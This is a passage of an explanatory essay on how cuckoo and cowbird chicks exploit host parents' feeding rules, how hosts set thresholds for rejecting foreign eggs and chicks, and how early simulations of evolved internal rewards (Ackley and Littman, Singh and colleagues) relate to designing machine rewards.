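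An example with invented weights shows how this could work. Suppose the parents add 2 points for each warbler mouth and 1 point for each call per second. Four warbler chicks that together call 3.6 times a second score 8 + 3.6, or 11.6. A cuckoo's mouth is bigger than one warbler chick's but doesn't match four of them, so suppose it scores 6. The cuckoo needs 5.6 calls a second to reach the same total. This would explain why it calls faster than a brood even though it needs only as much food as a brood does.

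The real feeding rule is harder to write down. The researchers worked out one equation relating a chick's need to its begging and another relating begging to the parents' behaviour. Sridhar asked if they could combine the two to test whether parents supply exactly what chicks demand. Kilner said they could not, because the equations use different units and she saw no way round that.

The 1998 paper had said that the cuckoo's calls mimic a brood. A year later, Kilner, Noble and Davies argued that the cuckoo succeeds because its one mouth and very fast calling have the right total effect on a parent that combines the two signals. They rejected mimicry of the brood's signals as the explanation, because no real brood combines one mouth with such fast calling.

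### The red gape and the false ones

The inside of a young cuckoo's mouth, its gape, is a much brighter red than that of its hosts' chicks, so it was a natural candidate for a supernormal stimulus, like the exaggerated eggs and beaks of the earlier experiments. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested this by reddening the mouths of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the reddened chicks no more food than their unaltered nestmates.

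That comparison could only show which chick the parents preferred. A redder mouth might instead make them bring more food to the whole nest, which is what a lone cuckoo needs. So the researchers also changed the mouth colour of entire reed warbler broods, and the feeding rate did not change. They concluded that the cuckoo's red gape had not evolved to exploit a preference in these three hosts, but said mouth colour might matter under some conditions.

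Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which also pushes out the host's young, makes the nest appear to hold more mouths. Tanaka and Ueda (2005) reported in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* that the chick has a patch of skin on its wing the same colour as its gape, and shows it when a parent arrives with food. Later experiments found that the patches increase feeding, and observers have seen hosts try to put food into them. Kilner had found that one common cuckoo chick must look or sound like several, and she regards the patches as another solution to that problem.

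Research on the hawk-cuckoo also revived the idea of a supernormal colour. Many birds see ultraviolet light, which humans can't, so a chick that looks convincingly red to an experimenter may look quite different to its parents. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, measured the colours of hawk-cuckoo chicks and of the red-flanked bluetail chicks they replace, then modelled how strongly each would stimulate a bird's eye. The cuckoo's signals were more visible, especially the wing patch, and reflected more ultraviolet. The researchers suggested that such colours evolved to stand out in a dark nest.

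A more visible colour could help a parent find the chick's mouth without making the parent bring more food. Tanaka and colleagues said that experiments on the hosts' responses were still needed. Their work makes the earlier negative result weaker evidence against exaggerated colours in general, but it does not show that a warbler finds a common cuckoo's gape irresistible.

### Hosts that bring less

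If cuckoo calls exploit something common to all parent birds, they should work on species that rarely raise cuckoos. Li Tian and colleagues tested this on barn swallows in north-eastern China, in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*. In the 2019, 2021 and 2023 breeding seasons, they fixed a speaker near each nest and filmed the parents' visits for an hour under each condition. In one condition, which they ran at 93 nests, the speaker was silent. In the others, it played recordings of swallow chicks, of cuckoos raised by oriental reed warblers or, in 2023 only, of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

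Male swallows made fewer feeding visits when they heard either kind of cuckoo than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing. Females made fewer visits only when they heard the cuckoos from reed warbler nests. The researchers had expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

Several details of the design make the drop hard to interpret. The silent hour always came first, so anything that changed during testing could look like an effect of the sounds. The comparison between cuckoo and swallow calls is better, because those came in random order, but the cuckoo recordings were about 3.5 to 6 decibels quieter. The researchers recorded all the calls of a swallow-raised cuckoo from one chick, about 20 days old, on a phone. The results for swallow-chick calls did not differ consistently from those for silence either, so the method may have been poor at detecting an increase. The experiment is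 better evidence that cuckoo calls fail to stimulate these swallows than that the calls put them off.

Other species do respond to foreign calls. Tian and colleagues cite a study in which red-winged blackbirds, an American species that does not raise common cuckoos, brought more food in response to cuckoo calls than to cowbird calls. Gloag and Kacelnik, in *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, played house wrens the trembling calls of shiny cowbirds, which are nothing like the short "chip" of a wren chick. They matched the two calls for rate and loudness, and the cowbird calls still increased feeding. Great tits, which are not hosts of this cowbird, also fed their chicks more when they heard the cowbird calls. So a call can increase feeding without resembling the calls of a bird's own young, but resemblance may matter more to some species than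 to others.

Bell's vireo, a small North American songbird, can underfeed a foreign chick even when the chick calls fast enough. In *Mismatched begging displays between foreign and host offspring reduce brood parasite fitness*, Rivers, Blundell and Rothstein (2014) put a single cowbird in each of 13 vireo nests and a single blackbird in each of 10 others. They compared these with 14 nests that held one to four vireo chicks, filming each nest for three hours when the chicks were five days old. The foreign chicks called at least as fast, on average, as a brood of four vireos, yet the parents brought them significantly less food.

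Feeding also seemed to depend more on begging in the vireo broods than it did for the foreign chicks. Calling rate statistically accounted for 64% of the variation in feeding in the vireo broods, and the area of open mouths accounted for 78%, compared with 1% and 4% for the foreign chicks. The study design may explain part of this difference. The vireo broods ranged from one chick to four, so mouths, calls and food would tend to increase together, while every foreign chick was alone. Rivers and colleagues suggested that the vireos were tuned to the lower-pitched calls of their own young, or that one mouth of the wrong colour was not enough of a stimulus.

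The underfed chicks grew poorly. Cowbirds alone in vireo nests weighed 15.2 grams on average, against 18.7 grams for cowbirds that shared a dickcissel's nest with two host chicks. Because the host species also differed, the gap does not measure the effect of nestmates alone. None of the 13 cowbirds starved. The researchers also put 13 blackbirds in vireo nests, though predators reduced the number of nests they could film, and at least 2 of the blackbirds apparently starved.

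### When size or position does the work

A parasite may get more than its share because its mouth is closer to the parent, rather than because the parent prefers its begging. Lichtenstein and Sealy watched yellow warblers feed nests that held both brown-headed cowbird and warbler chicks, and found that the parents usually fed whichever chick reached highest. When they placed a cowbird and a warbler chick at the same distance from the parent, the two were equally likely to be fed. Cowbirds did well because they were larger and begged intensely, which usually put their mouths closest to the parent.

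Size had a similar effect among indigo buntings. Cowbird chicks in bunting nests got more than twice as much food as the bunting chicks. Dearborn then moved six-day-old buntings, which are as big as two-day-old cowbirds, into nests with two-day-old buntings. The older buntings got more food than their smaller nestmates and about as much as a cowbird of their size would have. Cowbirds also begged sooner and for longer than the buntings beside them, so Dearborn and Lichtenstein allow that exaggerated begging adds to the advantage of size.

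A parasitic chick that is smaller than its nestmates can beg harder than they do and still get less food. Lichtenstein filmed rufous-bellied thrushes at nests that each held one thrush chick and one shiny cowbird chick, which weighs about half as much. The parents generally fed the cowbird only when their own chick begged weakly or not at all. If the thrush chick started to beg, they sometimes pulled the food back out of the cowbird's mouth. The cowbird starved in 68.7% of the nests. Small thrush chicks in comparable nests did better, so the parents seem to have treated the cowbird differently and not just favored the larger chick.

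### Why a brood's ration and no more

The biologist Arnon Lotem asked in 1998 why a cuckoo should sound like several chicks instead of one exceptional chick. He argued that one chick can use only so much food, and feeding it more doesn't help the parents leave more descendants. Parents may therefore never have evolved to give extra food to a chick that begs harder than their own best chick would when starving. A brood of four can use much more food before the benefit to the parents levels off.

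Suppose one chick can use 10 insects an hour and a brood of four can use 40. A cuckoo that begged like a single desperate chick could then expect about 10, however extreme its display, but by sounding like a brood it can get the parents to work towards 40. In this account the parents set the limit, because their response evolved according to what feeding achieved as well as how loudly the chicks called. A machine that receives a fixed reward for every extra smile has no such limit unless its developers give it one.

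Lotem also asked why a warbler chick does not call like a brood to get more from its own parents. A chick in a nest of four would do all the extra calling but share the food it brought. If the calling cancelled out the benefit of two insects and brought in four more, each chick would get about one, and the caller would end up worse off than its silent siblings. A lone cuckoo would keep all four. This explanation works only if fast calling brings food to the nest as a whole, while something else, such as stretching highest, decides which chick eats. Lotem offered it as a direction for research. He also suggested that fast calling might be easier for a cuckoo, which begs in a squat posture and has no siblings to outreach.

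The cuckoo chick demands a lot for one bird. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested several explanations for its rapid calling. Dearborn and Lichtenstein report from that work that it called for more food than host young did, relative to the energy it used each day. But it still gets roughly as much food as a brood of host young. Reed warblers can do more, at least briefly, since they work harder when experimenters enlarge their broods. Davies suggested that a cuckoo might not benefit from pushing its hosts to work at a rate they have not evolved to sustain.

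Kilner told Sridhar that host chicks help a cowbird by drawing more food to the nest, but that a cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share. By clearing the nest, a parasite avoids losing food to its nestmates but has to do all the begging itself.

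## Why most hosts are fooled and some are not, in work since 1979

A cuckoo chick destroys its hosts' whole brood, so selection should favour warblers whose feeding rules exclude cuckoo chicks. Biologists have offered two main explanations for why so many hosts still accept parasites. Either the hosts haven't yet evolved a defence, or a defence would make them lose more young than the cuckoos do.

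### Lag and equilibrium

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the reasoning behind the first explanation, evolutionary lag, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). Hosts that reject odd eggs leave more young, which favours cuckoos whose eggs match better. Those cuckoos in turn favour hosts that are better at spotting foreign eggs. Selection is stronger on the cuckoo, because every living cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, whereas many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. A host can therefore lag behind for a long time, especially if the parasite is new to it.

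Some of the best evidence for lag comes from North America, where the brown-headed cowbird has spread over the last two centuries as people cleared forests. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein that compared the cowbird's old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with forest species that met it only recently. The old hosts rejected cowbird eggs more often, even after the researchers allowed for how many young each species loses to a cowbird. Species that lose more young also rejected more eggs among the old hosts but not among the new ones, as one would expect if selection had not yet had time to work on the new hosts.

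The rival explanation is that acceptance is an equilibrium, in which rejecting eggs would do the host more harm than good. *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1995) reports that great reed warblers in central Japan rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs. When tested with eggs that looked very unlike their own, 94% of the birds rejected them. Nearly every bird could reject an egg, so the ones that accepted cuckoo eggs did not lack the ability, as some might if the population were still evolving a defence. The paper concludes that the birds were balancing the danger of cuckoos against the danger of throwing out their own eggs.

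The Japanese site is an awkward place to demonstrate an equilibrium because observers had found no cuckoos there 30 years earlier. Lotem and his co-authors thought the warblers had either kept the habit of rejecting eggs after earlier contact with cuckoos or acquired it by interbreeding with birds from other areas.

A model by Takasu and colleagues, which Davies summarises, shows how a mixture of accepting and rejecting hosts could last. As rejection spreads among the hosts, cuckoos raise fewer young and become scarcer. Once cuckoos are scarce enough, a host that ejects eggs loses more of its own by mistake than it saves, so rejection stops spreading before all hosts become rejecters.

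Davies concluded that each explanation is probably right for some species. Equilibrium is plausible for the reed warbler, whose cuckoos lay eggs much like its own, but less so for the dunnock, which lays plain turquoise eggs and accepts a pale brown, densely spotted cuckoo egg beside them. The question was still open in 2023, when the modelling paper *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* gave both explanations for why hosts tolerate eggs that match poorly.

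### When it pays to eject an egg

Kern Reeve worked out the general form of the equilibrium argument in 1989. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review that Reeve co-wrote, describes how an animal can mistakenly accept an impostor or reject its own young when the two look partly alike. A rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Reeve's acceptance threshold is the point at which something looks unusual enough for the animal to reject it. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets impostors and how much it loses by each mistake.

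Suppose a warbler is sure that four of the eggs in its nest are its own but unsure about a fifth. Ejecting the fifth egg loses one egg if it is the warbler's own, while keeping it loses the other four if it is a cuckoo's. If the chance that it is a cuckoo's is *p*, keeping it loses 4*p* eggs on average and ejecting it loses 1 − *p*, so the warbler should eject it when *p* is above 20%.

Suppose that 90% of cuckoo eggs look suspicious to the warbler, but so do 10% of its own. If 2% of these fifth eggs are parasitic, 1,000 of them will include 20 cuckoo eggs, of which 18 look suspicious, and 980 warbler eggs, of which 98 look suspicious. Only 18 of the 116 suspicious eggs, or about 16%, come from a cuckoo, so the warbler should keep a suspicious egg. If 30% are parasitic, 1,000 eggs will include 270 suspicious cuckoo eggs and 70 suspicious warbler eggs. The chance that a suspicious egg is a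 cuckoo's is then about 79%, and the warbler should eject it. The cuckoo's egg is equally well disguised in both cases, and is safer in the first only because cuckoos are rarer.

The warbler could also change what it counts as suspicious. This table compares four rules by how many eggs a population would lose per 1,000 doubtful eggs. The percentages are again invented.

| Rule | Cuckoo eggs ejected | Own eggs ejected | Loss if 2% are parasitic | Loss if 30% are | Loss if 50% are |
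|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every egg | 0% | 0% | 80 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Eject only very odd eggs | 50% | 1% | 50 | 607 | 1,005 |
| Eject suspicious eggs | 90% | 10% | 106 | 190 | 250 |
| Eject slightly unusual eggs | 99% | 30% | 295 | 222 | 170 |

The best rule for warblers becomes stricter as cuckoos become more common. When the cuckoo frequency is 2%, warblers that follow the strictest rule lose more than three times as many eggs as those with no defence, and nearly all the eggs they lose are their own.

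Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik made a similar calculation in 1996 using field data on reed warblers. They calculated that a warbler that accepts every egg has four eggs if no cuckoo has visited and effectively none if one has. A warbler that tries to eject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. When it picks the right one, it still cracks an average of half an egg of its own. It averages 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and about 3.6 in an unparasitised one. Rejecting leaves a warbler with more eggs on average only if cuckoos parasitise more than 19% of nests. At the British average of 6%, an accepting warbler would keep about 3.76 eggs and a rejecting one about 3.49.

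The warblers' behaviour fits this calculation fairly well. They accepted 97% of model eggs that resembled their own and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. When the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected the model egg in 56% of cases. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it, so the warblers should not reject an egg every time they see a cuckoo.

Reed warblers also reject fewer foreign eggs when cuckoos become rarer. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies reports calculations suggesting that genetic change could not have happened so fast, so individual birds were probably adjusting to how many cuckoos were about. Hauber, Moskát and Bán, in *Experimental shift in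 hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, found that great reed warblers can adjust even faster, changing which eggs they reject within a single bout of laying.

Reeve's models have also predicted results reasonably well in other animals. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited the models, 45 of which derived a hypothesis from them. About 80% of those 45 reported results that agreed with the prediction, and 9% reported results that disagreed. Scharf and colleagues counted papers and did not do a formal meta-analysis, and over half of the data-driven papers that cited Reeve were about insects.

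One of the exceptions was a wasp species whose nests are parasitised by another wasp. The models predicted that workers in parasitised nests would become stricter towards intruders. Instead, they accepted more intruders and also rejected more of their own nestmates. A stricter or looser threshold should reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other, so the parasite may have interfered with the workers' ability to tell nestmates from intruders. Scharf and colleagues suggested extending the models to include such manipulation.

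### What a host learns from its first brood

Some hosts that eject odd eggs still feed cuckoo chicks that look nothing like their own. In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), Arnon Lotem argued that how birds learn may explain this difference.

Hosts seem to learn what their eggs look like from the eggs they find in their nests. To test this in great reed warblers, Lotem and his colleagues painted some of the birds' own eggs dark brown. In one group of nests, they let females lay normally and swapped one egg for a brown one on the fifth morning. In another, they swapped each egg for a brown one soon after it was laid, so that the female hardly saw her own. If she sat on the brown eggs for three days, they gave her back one of her originals to see whether she would reject it. In a second experiment, they removed some females' first clutches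 and tested those females with a painted egg when they nested again. Both experiments indicated that a bird's earlier experience with its own eggs affected which eggs it rejected.

A young female has reason to learn slowly, because the eggs in one clutch vary in shade and she would throw out some of her own if she rejected every odd one. Among great reed warblers, the younger females' eggs varied more. Slow learning could explain why hosts accepted foreign eggs more often in the middle of the season, when more of the breeding females are young. Hauber's team put 3D-printed eggs, painted like those of robins or cowbirds, into American robins' nests, and Knowable Magazine reported that the robins also got better with practice at rejecting the foreign ones.

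A host can learn to recognise its own eggs fairly safely, because even a parasitised clutch consists mostly of them. Learning to recognise chicks is more dangerous, because a common cuckoo throws the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest within hours of hatching. A host with a cuckoo in its first brood would see only the cuckoo, learn to treat cuckoo chicks as its own, and reject its real chicks in every later brood.

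A simple calculation shows how much this mistake matters. Suppose warblers breed three times, raise four chicks whenever there is no cuckoo, and meet a cuckoo in 10% of their nests. A warbler that feeds any chick will raise 3 × 0.9 × 4 chicks on average, or 10.8. Now suppose another warbler learns from its first brood. It has a 10% chance of starting with a cuckoo, in which case it never raises any young. If it starts with its own chicks, it rejects any later cuckoo, but by then the cuckoo has already destroyed the brood. If abandoning the cuckoo gives it time to raise two chicks in a new nest, it averages 3.8 chicks in each of its two later breeding attempts. Overall, the learner raises 0.9 × (4 + 3.8 + 3.8) chicks on average, or about 10.4. Even if every new nest produced a full brood of four, the learner would only match the warbler that feeds any chick.

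The calculation changes when the parasite grows up beside the host's young, as cowbirds do. A parent whose first nest is parasitised then learns to accept both kinds of chick, so it goes on feeding both but doesn't reject its own. Lotem's model therefore predicts that hosts will learn to recognise chicks mostly where host and parasite chicks grow up together, and he noted that most known cases were of this kind.

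Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objected that the model assumes a bird with no breeding experience cannot reject a parasite. In many hosts, first-year birds do reject foreign eggs, and a response that needs no learning can't be mislearned in a bird's first breeding attempt. But the evidence on inexperienced birds is mixed. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, a 2014 paper, reports that inexperienced hosts accept foreign eggs and older ones discriminate more finely.

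Grim also thought that biologists had underestimated how often hosts reject chicks. Few studies followed parasitic chicks until they left the nest, and people had judged by eye whether a chick looked foreign, although birds see colours that people cannot. A host could also reject a slow-growing cuckoo without knowing what its own chicks look like, if it stopped feeding any brood that needed care for longer than its own young ever need. Lotem's argument gives a good reason why hosts of the common cuckoo don't learn their chicks' looks from the first brood, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of defence.

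### Hosts that turn cuckoo chicks away

Some Australian hosts reject cuckoo chicks, even though the cuckoos clear the nest of the hosts' own eggs and chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, studied superb fairy-wrens, which two species of cuckoo parasitise. The wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and 100% of nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never abandoned a brood of their own.

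Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, while the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally. The researchers suggested that rejection by hosts had led bronze-cuckoos to evolve chicks that resemble the hosts' own, which would explain why the specialist fools the wrens more often. Wrens that abandon the nest have already lost their own brood to the cuckoo, but they avoid weeks of feeding it and have time to nest again.

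The wrens' chicks apparently learn a kind of password before they hatch. In *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) found that females call to their eggs and that the nestlings' begging calls later contain an element of the mother's call. To test whether chicks inherit the call, the researchers moved eggs between nests. The chicks' calls were most like their foster mothers' and less like their genetic mothers'. Cuckoo chicks' calls were the least similar. When the researchers played recordings of begging to adult wrens, the adults responded more to the calls of young hatched in their own nest than to those of cuckoos or other wrens' young.

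Cuckoos may fail to learn the password because they hatch too soon. According to *Forging a New Link*, a commentary on the experiment, the mother starts calling on the tenth day of incubation, which gives her own embryos five days to learn the call before they hatch but a cuckoo only two. This also avoids the danger Lotem described, because the mother teaches the call to her chicks, so a cuckoo in her first nest would not teach her the wrong one.

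The password defence has clear limits. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* reports that 60% of the wrens in Langmore's study kept the Horsfield's cuckoo, and that Colombelli-Négrel found very little parasitism at her own site. The playbacks show that wrens respond less to the wrong call, but not how many cuckoo chicks they turn away because of it.

Gerygones, small Australasian songbirds, have a quicker defence. *Evicting cuckoo nestlings from the nest* (Sato, Tokue and colleagues, 2010) describes parents that pick up a living cuckoo chick with their bills and throw it out. Grim, who reviewed this study and a similar one by Tokue and Ueda, explains that parents can save their whole brood if they act soon enough after the cuckoo hatches. Both teams filmed the evictions and also watched nests without cuckoos for comparison.

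The gerygones' error rate is less certain. Grim reports many rejection errors in the study by Sato and colleagues and none in the one by Tokue and Ueda, but both samples were small. He also wanted better evidence that the chicks the gerygones threw out were healthy, because birds are known to remove sick or dead young.

Fan-tailed gerygones may be able to identify cuckoo chicks by sight alone. In New Caledonia, they usually eject shining bronze-cuckoo chicks within 24 hours of hatching, according to *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*. Chicks don't develop a distinct begging call until they are three or four days old, so the parents probably don't rely on the call. Cuckoo and gerygone chicks do differ in where their down grows and how dense it is.

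Large-billed gerygones that throw out cuckoo chicks still accept cuckoo eggs. Sato, Mikami and Ueda (2010) suggested that an extra egg in the nest can protect the host's own. A cuckoo often removes an egg before laying, and several cuckoos may visit the same nest. If a second cuckoo takes one egg at random from a nest with two gerygone eggs and one cuckoo egg, it will take a gerygone egg two times out of three. If the gerygones had already ejected the cuckoo egg, the second cuckoo would take one of theirs every time. Keeping the cuckoo egg helps only if the parents can remove the chick after it hatches and before it pushes their own eggs or chicks out of the nest.

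Grim had a more general explanation for why defences against chicks and eggs seldom occur together. A host that ejects cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so a better response to chicks would hardly increase the number of offspring it leaves. Selection strongly favours that response only when many cuckoo eggs escape ejection. Fairy-wrens fit this pattern. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* lists them as ejecting only 10.6% of model eggs that look unlike their own.

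When hosts reject chicks, the cuckoos evolve too. *Cuckoo Chicks Are Sleeper Agents in Evolutionary Arms Race*, in Scientific American, reports that the chicks that best resemble the host's young survive. In northern Queensland, little bronze-cuckoos use two gerygone species as hosts and have divided into two subspecies, each with chicks that resemble the young of a different host. Researchers extracted DNA from the shells of museum eggs and found that the subspecies differ genetically. Geographic separation cannot explain the split, because the two subspecies live side by side.

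Resemblance alone is weaker evidence that hosts screen chicks. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*, a 2026 paper, found that young cuckoos raised by one babbler species sound like that host's young, although nobody has recorded the babblers rejecting a cuckoo. The cuckoo may simply have evolved a call that gets food from several kinds of babbler.

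### How much a parasite can exaggerate

A parasite that begs harder may get more food but may also be easier to detect. Holen and colleagues (2001) analysed this trade-off in *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* using game theory, the study of how one party's best choice depends on what others do. In their model, a parasite chooses how strong a signal to send, and hosts either accept every signaller or use signal strength to identify parasites. The parasite is sure to be accepted only if its signal stays below a limit that depends on how common parasites are.

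In a simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, a host that accepts every chick loses 1 unit for each unit of a parasite's signal, because a stronger signal gets more food from the host. A host that rejects strong signals avoids this loss, but loses an average of 0.5 units per honest brood because some of its own hungry chicks also beg hard. If 5% of broods are parasitic, rejecting strong signals is better only when the parasite's signal is above 9.5 units, since 0.05 × 9.5 equals 0.95 × 0.5. If 25% are parasitic, the threshold falls to 1.5 units. A rare parasite can therefore exaggerate much more than a common one.

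Holen and colleagues found only one stable outcome, in which hosts accept all signallers and parasites send whatever signal suits them best, as long as it is below the limit. If parasites become too common for this outcome to last, hosts that treat a very strong signal as evidence of a parasite can spread. The model fits the common cuckoo in Britain, which calls faster than a whole brood and parasitises few nests. But this is a single case, and the cuckoo may have other reasons not to beg harder, such as its hosts being able to bring only so much food.

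### Screening claims of need

When Lotem and his colleagues painted some of the great reed warblers' own eggs light brown, the birds threw many of them out, although only the colour had changed. Any caregiver that screens claims of need by their appearance risks the same mistake. A charity could catch more false applications by insisting that each one resemble a typical case, but it would then turn away more people whose need is real but looks unusual.

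How strict a caregiver should be also depends on which mistake does more harm. In the egg example, accepting an impostor was four times as bad as rejecting a genuine egg. In a hospital, turning away a sick person may be far worse than examining someone who is pretending. If it is ten times as bad, the hospital should turn a patient away only when the chance that they are pretending is above about 91%, so a rule copied from the warblers would be much too strict.

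A caregiver's screening also won't improve unless its mistakes affect what selection keeps. Davies reports that birds cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. Their ancestors lost little or nothing to cuckoos, so selection did not favour a defence. Similarly, training improves how an AI system screens requests for help only if wrong decisions lower its score. Someone it wrongly turns away may leave without rating it, and then training won't correct the mistake.

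## Smiles and evolved rewards in the first machine versions, 1991 to 2010

Selection can give an animal a fixed response to a cue, or it can give the animal a liking that guides what it learns. A young bird that inherits a taste for sweetness can learn which berries to eat. In the early 1990s David Ackley and Michael Littman, researchers at the American company Bellcore, gave simulated creatures such inherited likings. A decade later Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building a liking for human happiness into machines.

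### Creatures that inherited their goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. An agent needed food to stay alive and could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. No rule scored the agents, but some left more descendants than others, as in nature.

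Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes the two small neural networks that controlled each agent. The action network took in what the agent sensed and chose one of four directions to move. The evaluation network used the same information to rate the agent's situation with a single number. An agent inherited its evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, and the starting settings of its action network, which experience could change.

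After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. A learning rule made that move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. For example, an agent whose evaluation was 0.4 with food two squares away and 0.6 with food next to it would learn to walk towards food. An agent whose evaluation rose near predators would likewise learn to walk towards them, and would probably leave few descendants. Offspring inherited their parents' genes, with occasional mutations, but nothing their parents had learned.

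Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with others that did only one of these or neither. Each run ended when every agent had died or a million steps had passed. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, though learning alone did almost as well. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Ackley and Littman suspected that a good way to evaluate situations is easier to find than good behaviour. "Being near food is good" is a simple rule, but the moves needed to reach food depend on where the agent and its predators are.

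The original paper reported no statistical tests and few of its settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping each run after 2,000 steps.

| What the population had | Mean steps before extinction or cut-off |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
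| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
| Neither, with random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

In the new results, evolution with learning again did best, and evolution alone again did worse than random movement. Unlike in the original, fixed random networks did slightly better than random movement. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo had to choose many settings themselves, which may explain the difference.

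Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far beyond a million steps and measured how quickly its genes changed. Mutation affects all genes equally, but selection removes mutations that harm their carriers, so important genes change slowly. The agents also carried genes that did nothing, for comparison. The genes for evaluating food changed most slowly during the first 600,000 steps. After that, the genes for the starting behaviour did, and the evaluation genes varied more from agent to agent.

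Mitchell explains this as a case of the Baldwin effect, James Mark Baldwin's 1896 proposal that a learned behaviour can in time become inherited. The early agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed an evaluation that favoured being near it. Learning kept them alive long enough for mutations to produce agents that approached food from birth. Those agents needed the evaluation less, so selection did less to preserve it.

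An agent from late in the run could therefore head straight for food even if it had inherited little liking for it. In a world where it had to learn again, it might learn the wrong things from its altered evaluation. Nobody tested this in the original run, and the 2026 trials were far too short to show such a change. But the possibility is a reason not to infer a machine's goals from its good behaviour in familiar conditions.

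An evaluation can also mislead learning from the start. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could decide when to mate. When the reward was based on energy, the agents lost interest in mating as they learned, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers corrected this by adding a reward for mating itself. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, had argued that animals need an inborn way to judge how their actions affect reproduction, and that it must evolve along with the behaviour it judges.

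### The best reward for a limited learner

If evolution scores descendants, the obvious thing to build into an agent would be a reward for whatever counts towards having them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this is often not the best choice. They defined the best internal reward as follows:

*r*\* = the *r* in *R* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

*R* is the set of internal rewards the agent could have. The history *h* is everything that happens as a particular agent learns from reward *r* over its lifetime in some environment, and *F* gives the fitness of that history. E is the average over the environments the agent might be placed in. The formula compares rewards only by the fitness they lead to, so *r* need not resemble *F*. The problem's usual name comes from Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, on rewards for "bounded agents",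 meaning agents with limited abilities.

In one experiment, Singh and his colleagues used a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from one life to the next. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Eating satisfied it for a single step, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Drinking itself earned no fitness, but it removed the agent's thirst, which then had a 10% chance of returning on each step.

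The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. They simulated lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward they found distinguished between thirsty and not thirsty, although fitness did not:

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
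| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows mattered most. In those rows, thirst lowered the reward slightly, by 0.04 points a step.

This small penalty helps because the agent starts out knowing nothing. If it is rewarded only for eating, it gets no reward when it first drinks. It has to wander to the food and eat before its thirst returns, and only then can it start to connect water with reward. Even if it walks straight there, the food is at least five moves away, and the chance of still not being thirsty after five moves is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent penalized for thirst is better off as soon as it drinks, and it can then learn the route to the food while it is able to eat.

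An agent that already understood its world would not need the thirst penalty, because it could work out that drinking leads to eating. Given unlimited time, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used would also find the best behaviour from a reward for eating alone. The penalty helps because the agent has only one life in which to learn.

Every reward that did better than the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but giving this proxy too much weight could do harm. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent avoided thirst far more successfully but ate too little.

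In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and the boxes contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive in itself, so the agent spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. If food had never appeared, the same reward would have kept the agent opening empty boxes.

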